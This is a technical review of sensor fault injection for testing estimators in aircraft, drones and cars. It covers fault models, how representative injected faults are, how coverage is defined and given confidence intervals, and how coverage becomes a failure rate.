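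Ignoring common causes can badly understate the risk of sensors failing together. Suppose each of three sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. If the bay that houses them also overheats on one flight in 10,000, and this disables all three, joint failures are about 100,000 times as common as they would be if all failures were independent.

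Windmann and colleagues cite a real case in which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor on an ocean buoy. Most faults in their own tests could not reproduce this, because those faults were limited to half of the eligible channels. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that each fault affected all the redundant copies of a sensor.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Some of the formulas for a sensor that gives one number at a time, such as an accelerometer axis, also apply to a camera, which gives millions. A dead pixel is a stuck value at one point of the image, and a wrong white balance is a gain change in one or more colours. Other faults have to be modelled geometrically. If a knock turns a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, by 1° on its mount, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side. The displacement grows with distance, so a single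 bias can't describe it.

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Davide Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by origin: hardware (such as a cracked lens), environment (fog or mud), calibration (a crooked mount), the sensor's internal software (lost data), and combinations of these, which they call synergistic. In one such combination, a crack lets moisture into the lens, where it condenses and scatters light.

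Their toolkit has 94 routines for injecting these faults into recordings: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Fifteen of the camera routines imitate hardware faults, but only three of the radar routines do. Radars without moving parts are mechanically simpler, but researchers have also documented their hardware faults less, so the number of routines is a poor guide to how often each sensor breaks.

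Possenti and colleagues give faults that vary in strength four levels, from mild to extreme. They derive the effect of fog on lidar from physics. Light returning from a distance r weakens by a factor of exp(−2σr), where σ measures the density of the fog. If σ is 0.02 per metre, people can see about 196 metres, and an object 50 metres away returns only 14 per cent of the light it would in clear air. They had no such relation for most other faults, so they chose parameters that simply increase from one level to the next.

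The toolkit injects faults in bursts of consecutive frames. A crack keeps the same shape throughout a burst, while transient disturbances change from frame to frame. Faults that develop slowly, such as an ageing laser, can worsen from mild to extreme. Delays are one, two, four or eight frames, depending on severity. At the camera's ten frames a second, the longest delay is 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres a second travels 16 metres. The dataset's radar delivers only four frames a second, so the same setting delays its data by two seconds, in which the car travels 40 metres.

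The toolkit processes the three types of sensor independently and applies at most one fault to each frame, apart from the built-in combinations. To test a single cause that affects several sensors, such as a fog bank that degrades the camera and lidar together, an engineer would have to write matching schedules for each sensor.

Much of the camera list goes back to a 2020 failure mode and effects analysis by Secci and Ceccarelli. In this method, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. As Possenti and colleagues describe it, the study covers one type of sensor, includes calibration and software faults, and comes with its own injection tool, but does not cover combined faults. An analysis by component like this one groups a crack with a splash of mud because both affect the lens. The newer scheme also records the affected part, but it separates the two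 faults because a crack is damage and mud comes from outside.

Because some published lists of camera faults build on earlier ones, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists. FADE, a testing framework for self-driving systems, started from Secci and Ceccarelli's 2020 list, and Possenti and colleagues draw on both. A failure missing from the 2020 list could easily be missing from all three.

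### Fog, mud, a crooked mount and an attacker

Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more broadly than the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. They also use the word when equipment works as designed but not well enough, a source of hazards covered by ISO 21448. They place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental faults under ISO 21448, while combined faults can involve both.

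Fog exposes a performance limit of the camera, not a fault, since a working camera should produce a grey image of a foggy road. The formulas still work if x(t) stands for the image that the camera would have produced in clear air. Saturation can also be a performance limit or a fault. An accelerometer built for 2 g is working as designed when it outputs 2 g in a 3 g manoeuvre, and the mistake was installing it in that aircraft. The same accelerometer is faulty if damage has reduced its range to 1 g.

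Mud on a lens is harder to classify. Possenti and colleagues treat it as an external condition that exposes a limit of performance, because nothing has broken. But if the car has a washer that normally clears the lens and the washer pump has failed, the lens stays dirty because of a fault, even though the image is the same. The classification depends on whether the engineer counts the washer as part of the sensor system.

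A crooked mount is usually a fault in the strict sense, even though the sensor itself may work correctly. A lidar that has turned by 1° still measures every distance correctly, but the vehicle's software combines the measurements with a stored mounting angle that is now wrong. Possenti and colleagues add that misalignment caused by ageing could fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis.

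An attacker who freezes an accelerometer also causes a fault, which Avižienis and colleagues would classify as malicious. The network receives x(t₀) whether a chip has crashed or an intruder has taken over the data link, so the stuck-value formula fits both. The timing differs because an attacker can wait for the start of a steep turn, whereas the time of a chip crash doesn't depend on what the aircraft is doing. A tester who picks start times at random will rarely pick the start of a steep turn.

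The distinction also determines which data an engineer should use to estimate how often a problem will occur. The engineer can estimate how often a car will meet fog from weather records and planned routes, and how often a lidar will fail from repair records and component tests, but can't use either to estimate how often someone will attack the lidar.

### What makes an injected fault representative

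An engineer who uses injected faults to predict an estimator's behaviour in service assumes that the faults have realistic forms and sizes and occur in realistic proportions. Form includes timing, so a two-second freeze and a permanent one are different faults. Realistic forms alone are often enough for finding defects. Estimating how large the error becomes when a particular sensor fails also requires realistic sizes, and forecasting the overall share of faults that an estimator will survive requires realistic proportions as well.

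Published fault scales match real faults best in form. Windmann and colleagues include a fault in their scored tests only if experts or studies of sensor data have documented it and there is evidence that it recurs in real systems. Possenti and colleagues also took most of the faults in their toolkit for cars from published work, but they made the combined faults themselves by joining single ones. They say their routines imitate the visible symptoms of faults and do not simulate the physics.

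There is less evidence that modelled faults match real ones in size. Windmann and colleagues set the strength of each fault with a severity s between 0 and 1, and list the fault sizes in earlier studies that informed their choices.

| Fault | Sizes in earlier studies | Range in SensorFault-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 1.2–60% of the nominal value | 0 to 0.75 standard deviations |
| Gain change | Factor of 0.3–0.7 | Factor from 1 down to 0.25 |
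| Added noise | 0.5, 1.5 or 3 times the local standard deviation | 0 to 1 standard deviation |

The units do not match, so whether a benchmark fault is realistic depends on the channel. For an accelerometer with a mean of 1 g and a standard deviation of 0.2 g, the largest bias in the benchmark is 0.15 g, or 15 per cent of the nominal value. A bias of 60 per cent would be four times as large. Another weakness is that the noise sizes come from a study that itself injected noise into recorded signals, so they reflect those experimenters' choices.

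Severity in SensorFault-Bench also controls how many channels are faulty. For most of the faults, a severity of s makes 1 + ⌊s·(⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋ of the m channels faulty, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. With nine inputs, as in Smart-ADAHRS, this gives one faulty channel for severities below 0.25, three at 0.5 and five at 1. A fault confined to one sensor would therefore always be mild; a bias, for instance, would stay below 0.19 standard deviations. The test would never include a large bias in a single sensor, which is an ordinary way for equipment to fail. Windmann and colleagues also ran a variant with a fixed share of faulty channels to see how much the rule mattered.

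They acknowledge these limits. The settings make datasets comparable but do not estimate what happens in the field, and users can replace them with values from their own recorded faults. Possenti and colleagues also say they have not calibrated their severity levels against damaged sensors. They regard results from the toolkit as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. Their illustrations need similar caution, because for three of the lidar faults they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one that hid the most distant objects.

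Both leave the proportions of different faults to the user. Windmann and colleagues draw severity evenly from 0 to 1, so severe faults are as common as mild ones, which few engineers would expect in service. They judge each network by the type of fault it handles worst, so they don't need to decide how common each type is. The car toolkit lets users set the share of faulty frames and the mix of severity levels, but users have to get those figures from another source.

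Even a perfect list of faults can produce an unrepresentative experiment if the test inputs trigger some faults too rarely. *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments*, by Van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum, studied artificial bugs in ordinary programs and distinguished the faults that a tester inserts from those that the program executes. Test inputs generated in similar ways for two compression programs ran 74.1 per cent of the code in one and 43.0 per cent in the other. The code that did not run was not a random sample, since such code tends to include routines for handling rare conditions. The paper did not study sensors, but the same problem can arise with flight recordings. If a tester injects 50 freezes and 50 zero outputs at random times, and 90 per cent of the recorded time is level cruise, about five of the freezes will start during a manoeuvre, when the load factor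 is changing, while nearly all the zero outputs will change the load-factor reading. If real flights contain less cruise than the recordings, the campaign will include too few freezes that affect the reading, even if the tester chose the total number carefully.

### Synthetic faults beside recorded ones

*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) presents 1,396 logs from more than 52 hours of real drone flights, with no injected faults. The drones were quadrotors in six configurations, all running the PX4 flight controller, and flew mostly indoors, in places such as warehouses and sports halls. Experts marked the periods when the estimated position or movement did not match what the drone was doing. They found no anomaly in 900 flights. In 141 others, something looked wrong but they could not classify it.

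| Type of anomaly | Flights | Anomalous time (min:s) | Average per affected flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from cameras, lidar or other external sources | 197 | 77:02 | 23 s |
| Satellite position | 41 | 36:23 | 53 s |
| Altitude | 78 | 25:57 | 20 s |
| Mechanical or electrical | 47 | 12:43 | 16 s |

The durations are roughly in line with the longer faults that Khan and colleagues injected, which lasted up to 30 seconds. They support that choice only loosely, because the UAV-SEAD figures measure how long the estimate was wrong, which can be longer or shorter than the fault itself, and Kabaoglu and Sariel warn that their labels do not mark exact start and end times.

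Existing campaigns seem to match the proportions of real faults less well. External position sources account for half of the anomalous time, but Khan and colleagues did not inject faults into them. An engineer could not simply copy these proportions into a new campaign, because they depend on how much the drones used each source. External position data was available for over 51 hours and was anomalous for 2.5 per cent of that time, while satellite position data was available for only about four and a half hours and was anomalous for about 13 per cent of that time. For a fleet that flies outdoors, satellite faults might deserve far more weight than their share of the total anomalous time. The drones were also still under development during some of the flights, so a mature product would probably have anomalies in fewer flights than the roughly one in three seen here.

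Some of the recorded cases do not fit the basic formulas. In one flight, the distance sensor and the motor thrust both showed that the drone's height was changing, but the estimated height stayed flat because PX4's Kalman filter had rejected the correct measurements as outliers. The estimate looked like the output of a stuck sensor, although no sensor was stuck. In another flight, the estimated sideways position drifted and then jumped back to zero, although the drone's tilt had hardly changed. Kabaoglu and Sariel suspect poor tuning of the filter. Injecting faults only at the sensors could miss both problems unless the test flights happened to trigger them.

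The labels also don't identify the physical cause. A drifting estimate can come from a biased sensor, a calibration error or wind, and Kabaoglu and Sariel list both weak reception and deliberately falsified satellite data as possible sources of satellite anomalies. The logs contain the raw sensor signals, so an engineer could look for biases and freezes in them and measure their sizes, but would have to do this for each type of fault.

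A stronger test would compare synthetic and recorded faults directly. An engineer could fit the rate r to a recorded drift, inject the fitted drift into a healthy recording of a similar flight, and check whether the estimation error grows in the same way. Windmann and colleagues propose field studies that compare how networks rank under simulated and recorded faults. Matching rankings would support using synthetic faults to choose between networks, even if the estimation errors differed in size. Possenti and colleagues plan to compare their artificial weather with the real rain and snow in the driving dataset they used.

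Existing work covers parts of the comparison between modelled and real sensor faults. Brandl and colleagues adjusted their simulated sensors until they behaved like a real unit, which supports their model of a healthy sensor more than their model of a broken one. RflyMAD, a drone dataset that Kabaoglu and Sariel describe, contains 5,132 simulated cases and 497 real flights, with faults in accelerometers, gyroscopes and other parts. Comparing the two groups could show how well a simulator reproduces a real drone's response to a fault, but not whether the faults are realistic, because experimenters injected them in both groups.

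## Coverage as the share of faults an estimator survives

Testers usually summarize the hundreds or thousands of runs recorded in a fault-injection campaign as coverage, the probability that a system handles a fault correctly, given that a fault has occurred. Successes are easy to count when a computer either delivers a message or loses it. But an estimate always contains some error, so the tester must first decide how large an error to accept and for how long.

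### When a wrong estimate counts as a failure

If the tester sets a tolerance τ and a permitted duration d, the estimator fails when its error stays above τ for longer than d. For angle of attack, τ might be 2° and d half a second. Both numbers depend on how the estimate is used. A heavy aircraft barely responds to an error of 5° that lasts a tenth of a second, but a steady error of 2.5° could let it fly too close to a stall.

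With these two numbers and a record of alarms, the tester can sort the runs into four classes:

| Outcome | Estimation error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never exceeds τ | Not needed |
| Degraded | Exceeds τ, but never for longer than d | Not needed |
| Detected | Exceeds τ for longer than d | Early enough for the user to stop relying on the estimate |
| Silent failure | Exceeds τ for longer than d | None, or too late |

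Studies of computing hardware use similar classes. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which tests a chip for running neural networks on satellites, distinguishes incorrect results, hangs, errors that the chip detects and corrects, and faults that have no effect. An estimator can also hang, for instance if its preprocessing code crashes, but the autopilot can easily detect that the estimates have stopped.

If a tester instead required each faulty run to match the golden run exactly, nearly every fault would count as a failure, because almost any change to a network's input changes its output slightly. Skarin, Barbosa and Karlsson, in *Comparing and Validating Measurements of Dependability Attributes*, faced this problem with a controller for electronic brakes. They allowed its commands to differ from those of a fault-free run as long as the difference had no significant effect on the wheel. Of 1,000 bit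 flips injected into processor registers with one of their tools, only 228 left every command unchanged. Requiring identical commands would have put the controller's survival rate at 22.8 per cent, although its designers had deliberately accepted small deviations.

Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues, in *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions*, provide enough detail to show how much the criterion matters. They injected bit flips into a processor that controlled an engine's throttle, which opens between 0° and 70°. They compared its commands with fault-free ones every 15.4 milliseconds for ten seconds. They then tested a second version of the program, which checks for impossible values and replaces them with earlier ones. Their counts give the following coverage under three criteria:

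| What counts as a failure | Original program (9,290 faults) | With checks (2,372 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Any undetected wrong command | 94.98% | 94.77% |
| A command more than 0.1° off | 98.53% | 98.27% |
| Commands more than 0.1° off for longer than one step | 99.46% | 99.83% |

For the original program, raising the tolerance from zero to 0.1° cuts the number of failures from 466 to 137. Allowing a single bad command as well cuts it to 50. The checks turned serious failures into brief or small ones, so they improve coverage only under the most lenient criterion. The differences in the first two rows are within the sampling uncertainty. In the original program, 11 faults left the throttle fully open or fully closed until the end of the run, and none did in the version with checks.

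Because the choice of tolerance matters so much, it helps to report coverage at several values. Chen and colleagues used limits of 15°, 30°, 60° and 120° when they tested Ranger on steering networks. Even under the strictest limit, a steering angle that is 14° wrong counts as harmless, which may be too generous at motorway speed.

The timing of alarms can also change how a run is classified. Suppose the estimation error passes 2° one second after a fault begins, and an alarm sounds 0.4 seconds later. A tester who goes by the first event records a failure, while one who allows the autopilot half a second to react records a detected fault. Arlat and Moraes, in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, list eight patterns of alarms and failures, and the classification of three of them depends on such a rule. They recommend keeping detailed records of each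 run so that others can apply their own rules later.

An average estimation error can't replace a failure criterion. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, call a virtual sensor robust if faulty inputs change its output by no more than a given tolerance. Yet for their benchmark, MuViS-C, they mainly report root-mean-square errors averaged over fault types, channels and severities. An estimator that is always off by 1° has the same root-mean-square error as one that is exact 99 per cent of the time and off by 10° for the rest, but only the second ever exceeds a tolerance of 2°. They also use a measure closer to a failure criterion, the lowest severity at which some fault on some channel makes the network no better than always guessing the average of the training data.

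### Coverage as a weighted average

Once the tester has decided which outcomes count as correct handling, coverage is an average over faults and operating conditions, weighted by how often they occur together:

C = Σ p(f, a) · y(f, a)

The sum includes every combination of a fault f and an operating condition a. When a fault occurs, p(f, a) is the probability that it is fault f under condition a, so these probabilities add up to 1. The outcome y(f, a) is 1 if the estimator handles that combination correctly and 0 otherwise. If random noise makes the outcome vary between runs, y is the share of runs the estimator handles correctly. A detected fault counts as handled only if the aircraft can use the alarm, for example to switch to another source.

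Suppose 90 per cent of an accelerometer's faults are freezes and 10 per cent are zero outputs, and the aircraft spends 80 per cent of its time in cruise and the rest turning. If the estimator survives freezes in cruise but fails in every other case, its coverage is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. Multiplying the two shares is correct only if the type of fault doesn't depend on the flight condition. For example, ice forms on a vane mostly in cloud, where the air may also be rougher, so multiplying the shares would give the wrong weights.

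Operating conditions alone can change coverage considerably. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson ran one sorting program on one processor and varied only the initial order of the seven numbers it sorted. They injected 4,000 bit flips for each of 25 orders. The share of faults that led to undetected wrong results ranged from 7.80 to 13.67 per cent across the orders.

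Folkesson and Karlsson measured coverage separately for each block of the program, then predicted the total for a new input from the time it would spend in each block. This avoided a new campaign for every input. An engineer could do the same with phases of flight. If an estimator survives 95 per cent of faults in cruise and 60 per cent in turns, its predicted coverage is 93.3 per cent on an airliner that cruises 95 per cent of the time and 77.5 per cent on a training aircraft that turns half the time. The calculation assumes that turns are equally demanding on both aircraft, and Folkesson and Karlsson made a similar assumption about blocks of code. Their predictions could separate inputs with high, medium and low coverage but were not very accurate.

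Several other measures share the name "coverage". Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes. Neuron coverage, an adaptation for neural networks, is the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold for at least one test input. Both measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the software, so an estimator could have 100 per cent neuron coverage and still fail whenever a sensor freezes. Stoelinga and Timmer use "coverage" for the fraction of possible bugs that a set of tests has shown to be absent. Diagnostic coverage, a term from safety standards, is the share of a component's failure rate that built-in safety mechanisms detect or control. It rates those mechanisms, so a freeze that is harmless only because the aircraft is cruising does not raise it.

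### Coverage as a function of time

Handling a fault takes time, so Arlat and colleagues define coverage as C(t), the probability that the system correctly handles a fault within time t of the fault's start. They estimate it by dividing the number of runs in which the system does so by the total number of runs.

Suppose a tester injects 200 sensor faults, watches each for 60 seconds, and counts a fault as handled once a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor raises 100 alarms within half a second, 150 within two seconds and 170 within ten, but none after that. C(t) is therefore 0.50 at half a second, 0.75 at two seconds and 0.85 at ten. If the autopilot can tolerate a wrong angle for two seconds, the relevant figure is 0.75. *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* (Arlat and Crouzet, 1996) describes a system's dependability as particularly sensitive to both the final value of C(t) and how it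 rises.

The limited length of each run biases the result. An alarm that would have sounded after 70 seconds counts as missing in a 60-second run, so the estimate of C in this example is, if anything, too low. The bias is upward if the tester instead checks whether the estimation error stays within its tolerance. If a fault makes the estimate drift by 0.01° per second, the error takes 200 seconds to reach a tolerance of 2°, so the fault counts as harmless in a 60-second run. The average alarm delay can also mislead. In the example, it covers the 170 alarms but leaves out the 30 faults that the monitor missed, and Arlat and colleagues call this kind of average optimistic.

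### Which faults count as activated

Testers often exclude faults that had no chance to do harm. A flipped bit in memory has no effect until the program reads it, so many studies count a memory fault as activated only then. The network reads all its inputs at every step, so this rule counts every sensor fault as activated at once, even one that changes nothing, such as a sensor freezing in perfectly steady flight.

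A more useful rule for an estimator is to call a fault activated if the corrupted reading differs from the correct one by more than the sensor's normal noise. The Delta-4 team made a comparable check with current sensors on their injection probes. They found that 93 per cent of the injected faults had produced errors, and they calculated coverage from those experiments alone. A stricter rule that counted only faults that change the estimate would exclude cases in which the network received a wrong reading and gave it no weight, which the tester wants to count as successes.

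Suppose a tester injects 1,000 freezes. In 600 of them the reading stays within the noise. The other 400 are activated, meaning that they alter the reading, and 60 of these cause failures. The estimator therefore survives 94 per cent of injected faults and 85 per cent of activated ones. Either figure is usable, but any fault frequency combined with it must count the same faults. The 94 per cent goes with the frequency of all freezes, and the 85 per cent with the frequency of freezes that alter the reading.

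Coverage should exclude runs in which the tool never injects the fault. In tests of a small operating system, Skarin and colleagues discarded 501 of 1,000 register experiments because the program had not reached the chosen injection point. In the remaining 499, the task targeted by the bit flips produced correct output 444 times, or 89.0 per cent. Counting the discarded runs as successes would have raised this to 94.5 per cent.

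### The Delta-4 result

The almost 20,000 experiments on Delta-4 covered several versions of its hardware and software. In the best version, each machine connected to the network through a board that used duplicated circuits to check its own work. In 4,019 of the experiments Arlat and colleagues ran on this version, the fault produced an error, and the system failed to tolerate the fault in 18 of them. Its coverage was therefore 1 − 18/4,019, or 99.55 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 99.34 and 99.70 per cent.

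Coverage rose to 99.55 per cent, from a best of 90.32 per cent with the older board. The improvement is clearer in the share of errors that the system did not tolerate, which fell from 9.68 to 0.45 per cent, a factor of more than 20. The team credited mainly the new board, because the latest software made no significant difference on the old one.

According to the published percentages, the fault made one healthy machine leave the network along with the faulty one in 13 of the 18 failures, and all three healthy machines in the other five. The team put these shares into a reliability model, together with rates of failure and repair, and compared the network's mean time to first failure with that of a single machine. The network's time would be about 2,000 times as long if it could survive losing two machines at once, but about 500 times as long if losing even one healthy machine along with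 the faulty one brought it down.

With the confidence limits on coverage, the first gain ranges from 800 to 4,000 and the second from 400 to 800. The first range is wider because that estimate depends on only five failures. Both gains also depend on two assumptions in the model that the experiments did not test: that nine out of ten machine failures occur in the host computer, not the network board, and that the system always handles host failures correctly.

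### How many runs a campaign needs

If the tester draws each run independently according to p(f, a), the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the share of successes Ĉ estimates C. The simplest 95 per cent interval for n runs is Ĉ ± 1.96·√(Ĉ(1 − Ĉ)/n). It breaks down when coverage is close to 100 per cent. An estimator that survives 50 runs out of 50 would get an interval of zero width, as if 50 runs had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this:

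(Ĉ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(Ĉ(1 − Ĉ)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the formula gives a range from 92.9 to 100 per cent for the 50 successful runs. The published Delta-4 limits match the formula with z = 1.645, which gives 95 per cent confidence in each limit separately. For 95 per cent confidence in both limits together, the interval would be slightly wider, from 99.29 to 99.72 per cent.

To plan a campaign, the tester can solve the simple formula for the number of runs, n = 1.96²·C(1 − C)/e², where C is the coverage and e is the margin. A tester with no idea of the coverage can use C = 0.5, which gives the largest n, with 385 runs for a margin of five percentage points and 9,604 for one point. If the tester expects coverage near 95 per cent, 1,825 runs are enough for a margin of one point.

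The worst-case assumption is safe for planning a test but can be uninformative for reporting its results. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) applies it to a network that helps select which particle collisions the Belle II experiment records. With faults injected across the full design, only one of 5,908 runs passed, or 0.02 per cent. The worst-case margin for that many runs is about 1.3 percentage points, many times the pass rate. The Wilson interval is much tighter, from 0.003 to 0.1 per cent.

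High coverage takes many runs to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 99 per cent, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure, and to show that it is at least 99.9 per cent, 2,995.

These calculations assume that the campaign injects faults in realistic proportions. If it doesn't, the tester can calculate coverage for each class of fault and weight the results afterwards. Arlat and Moraes give an example of a system with three modules and 150 injected faults in each:

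| Module | Faults detected | Coverage | Share of real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 110 | 73% | 15% |
| 3 | 140 | 93% | 5% |

The campaign detected 350 of 450 injected faults, or 78 per cent. When each module is weighted by its share of real faults, coverage falls to 69 per cent. The margin of error rises from about 3.8 to 6.1 percentage points, because the module with most of the real faults received only a third of the runs. Giving that module 360 of the 450 runs, and dividing the rest among the other modules in proportion to their real faults, would have reduced the margin to about 4.2 points.

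Stratified sampling divides faults into groups and samples each group separately. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, developed ways to calculate confidence limits for coverage estimated this way. *TreeFI* (2026) applies stratification to faults inside neural networks. It groups weights and activations by value, then sets the number of faults to inject into each group according to how common the group is and how risky it appears.

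Weights are also necessary when one run stands for many. If a pitch-angle reading stays at exactly the same value for 40 seconds, a permanent freeze that begins at any moment in that period produces the same data. A tester needs only one run, but at 50 readings a second that run must count for 2,000 possible start times. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk show that giving every run the same weight lowered one program's measured coverage from 87.07 per cent to 53.83 per cent.

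### Why thousands of time windows can amount to a few trials

All these intervals require independent runs. Many networks read a short window of recent data that moves forward one reading at a time, so neighbouring windows are almost identical. Bang and colleagues used 64-reading windows, each of which shares 63 readings with the next. If an accelerometer freezes for a minute during a turn, a network that runs 50 times a second produces 3,000 estimates, but the tester has observed only one fault in one turn.

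A standard correction from survey statistics accounts for the correlation between windows from the same flight. If each flight contributes m windows, and outcomes within a flight have a correlation of ρ, then n windows are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose a tester records 3,000 windows from each of 20 flights, finds a coverage of 90 per cent, and ρ is 0.5. The 60,000 windows are equivalent to about 40 independent trials, so the margin of error is 9.3 percentage points. Ignoring the correlation would give a margin of 0.24 percentage points.

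Spacing the windows so that they don't overlap reduces their dependence but doesn't remove it, because they still come from the same aircraft, weather and manoeuvre. It is safer to treat each injected fault as one trial and to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole flights. Brandt and colleagues use overlapping test windows in MuViS-C and average their errors over 200 random resamples of the test set. If those resamples draw individual windows, their spread understates how much the result might change with a new set of recordings. Flying a few routes many times also produces dependent data. Khan and colleagues, for example, repeated each of ten missions with 84 different faults.

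Anything that carries over from one run to the next also breaks independence. Testers reset the system before each run to prevent this, but Skarin and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem when they injected the same 1,000 register faults into their brake controller with three tools. Pairs of tools produced identical results for 92.1 to 98.6 per cent of the faults. The differences came largely from memory the program had never initialised. Overall percentages were similar, so the differences mattered more for explaining individual failures than for estimating coverage.

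### How coverage can rise without any fewer failures

Schirmeier and colleagues argue that engineers should not use coverage to compare different programs. In their simplest example, a program stores the letters "Hi" in memory and then prints them. It uses 16 bits of memory for eight processor cycles, so a single bit flip can occur at 8 × 16 = 128 combinations of cycle and bit. Of these, 48 corrupt the output, so coverage is 62.5 per cent. They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing, which raises the number of combinations to 192. The same 48 are harmful, so coverage rises to 75 per cent.

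Excluding faults that the program never reads would prevent this trick. But Schirmeier and colleagues then replace the idle instructions with ones that read the two letters and discard them. The program now reads the additional faults, so they count as activated, and coverage returns to 75 per cent. They conclude that the line between activated and dormant faults is too vague to support a fair comparison.

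The same thing happened with a real protection method, which added checksums and duplicate copies to a test program called SYNC2. Coverage rose from 87.07 to 98.76 per cent, but the number of harmful faults also rose, from about 86 million to 502 million. The protected version ran 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, so there were far more opportunities for faults to occur. For another program, the same method cut the number of harmful faults by a factor of about 1,600, so the engineers could not tell from coverage alone where the method worked.

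The same argument applies to sensors. Suppose an estimator reads three equally reliable sensors and fails whenever one particular sensor is faulty, but never because of the other two. Its coverage is 2/3. If the designer adds three more sensors of the same reliability that have no effect on the estimator's output, coverage rises to 5/6, but the estimator fails just as often because the critical sensor breaks as often as before.

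Coverage can even rise while failures become more common. An estimator that reads 12 sensors and fails in 10 per cent of cases where one of them is faulty has a coverage of 90 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the original three-sensor estimator. But if every sensor develops one fault over some period, the 12-sensor estimator fails 1.2 times on average and the three-sensor estimator fails once.

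Schirmeier and colleagues propose comparing two programs by their absolute numbers of harmful faults. If a tester samples N of a program's w possible faults and F of the sampled faults cause failures, the estimated total is w·F/N. The chance of a fault striking during a run is roughly g·w, where g is the tiny probability of a fault at any one time and place, and the chance that such a fault does harm is F/N. The chance of a harmful fault during a run is therefore roughly g·w·F/N. Since g is the same for both programs, a tester can compare them using w·F/N alone.

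Suppose each sensor has 100,000 possible faults and the tester samples 1,000 of the 300,000 faults for the estimator with three sensors. About 333 cause failures, which implies 300,000 × 333/1,000, or roughly 100,000 harmful faults. With six sensors, about 167 of 1,000 samples cause failures, and 600,000 × 167/1,000 again gives roughly 100,000. The estimate correctly shows no improvement. It would have fallen if the network had used the additional sensors to compensate for the critical one.

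Coverage is still a fair way to compare two networks that read the same sensors and face the same faults in the same proportions. Absolute counts also have a limitation for sensors, which fail at different rates. Schirmeier and colleagues studied memory in which every bit is equally likely to flip at any moment, but a vane that ices up every winter should be given more weight than an accelerometer that lasts for decades. An engineer therefore has to multiply the share of harmful faults in each sensor by how often that sensor fails.

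## From coverage to a failure rate

An aircraft operator needs to know an estimator's failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. This rate depends on both coverage and how often faults occur.

### Adding up the faults that get through

Let faults of class i, such as frozen accelerometers, arrive λᵢ times an hour on average, and let Cᵢ be the estimator's coverage for that class. In a short time dt, such a fault arrives with probability λᵢ·dt, and the estimator mishandles it with probability 1 − Cᵢ. Adding up the classes and dividing by dt gives:

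failure rate ≈ Σ λᵢ(1 − Cᵢ)

If a sensor develops a fault once in 10,000 hours and coverage is 99.5 per cent, the estimator fails 10⁻⁴ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in two million hours. The next table splits this total among three classes, using invented figures.

| Fault | Faults per hour | Coverage | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero output | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
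| Frozen value | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.0% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drift | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 98.6% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All | 10 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Zero outputs make up 60 per cent of the faults but cause 12 per cent of the failures, while freezes, at 30 per cent of the faults, cause 60 per cent of the failures.

The sum is valid if the rates are constant, faults occur one at a time, and the estimator has returned to its original condition before the next fault. If a fault disables a sensor for the rest of the flight, the engineer needs a second set of coverage figures, measured without that sensor.

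Arlat and colleagues give a fuller expression for reliability, R(t), the probability that a system without repair runs for a time t without failing:

R(t) = 1 − Φ(t) + ∫₀ᵗ φ(τ)·C(t − τ) dτ

Φ(t) is the probability that the first fault arrives by time t, and φ is the corresponding density. The term 1 − Φ(t) is the probability that no fault arrives by then. The integral adds the probability that the first fault arrives at some time τ and the system handles it in the time that remains.

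If faults arrive at a constant rate λ and handling takes almost no time, the expression becomes 1 − (1 − C)(1 − e^(−λt)). For the sensor above, it gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on a ten-hour flight, the same as ten hours at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over 10,000 hours it gives 0.32 per cent, while the simple rate gives 0.50 per cent, because the expression ignores everything after the first fault. Arlat and colleagues consider this omission acceptable when missions are short compared with the time between faults. They add that fault-tolerant systems are usually much less likely to run out of spares than to mishandle a fault.

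The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012) applies this kind of calculation to a triplicated computer that shuts down a reactor. A University of Virginia team injected bit flips during simulated coolant leaks, then combined the measured coverage with representative hardware failure rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. In their model, a processor fault causes an unsafe failure only if two layers of checks both miss it, with coverages of 99.95 and 99.84 per cent, while a fault in an output module is checked only by the second layer. The three processors therefore contribute 3 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0005 × 0.0016, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ unsafe failures an hour. The three output modules contribute about 10⁻⁷, some 2,000 times as many.

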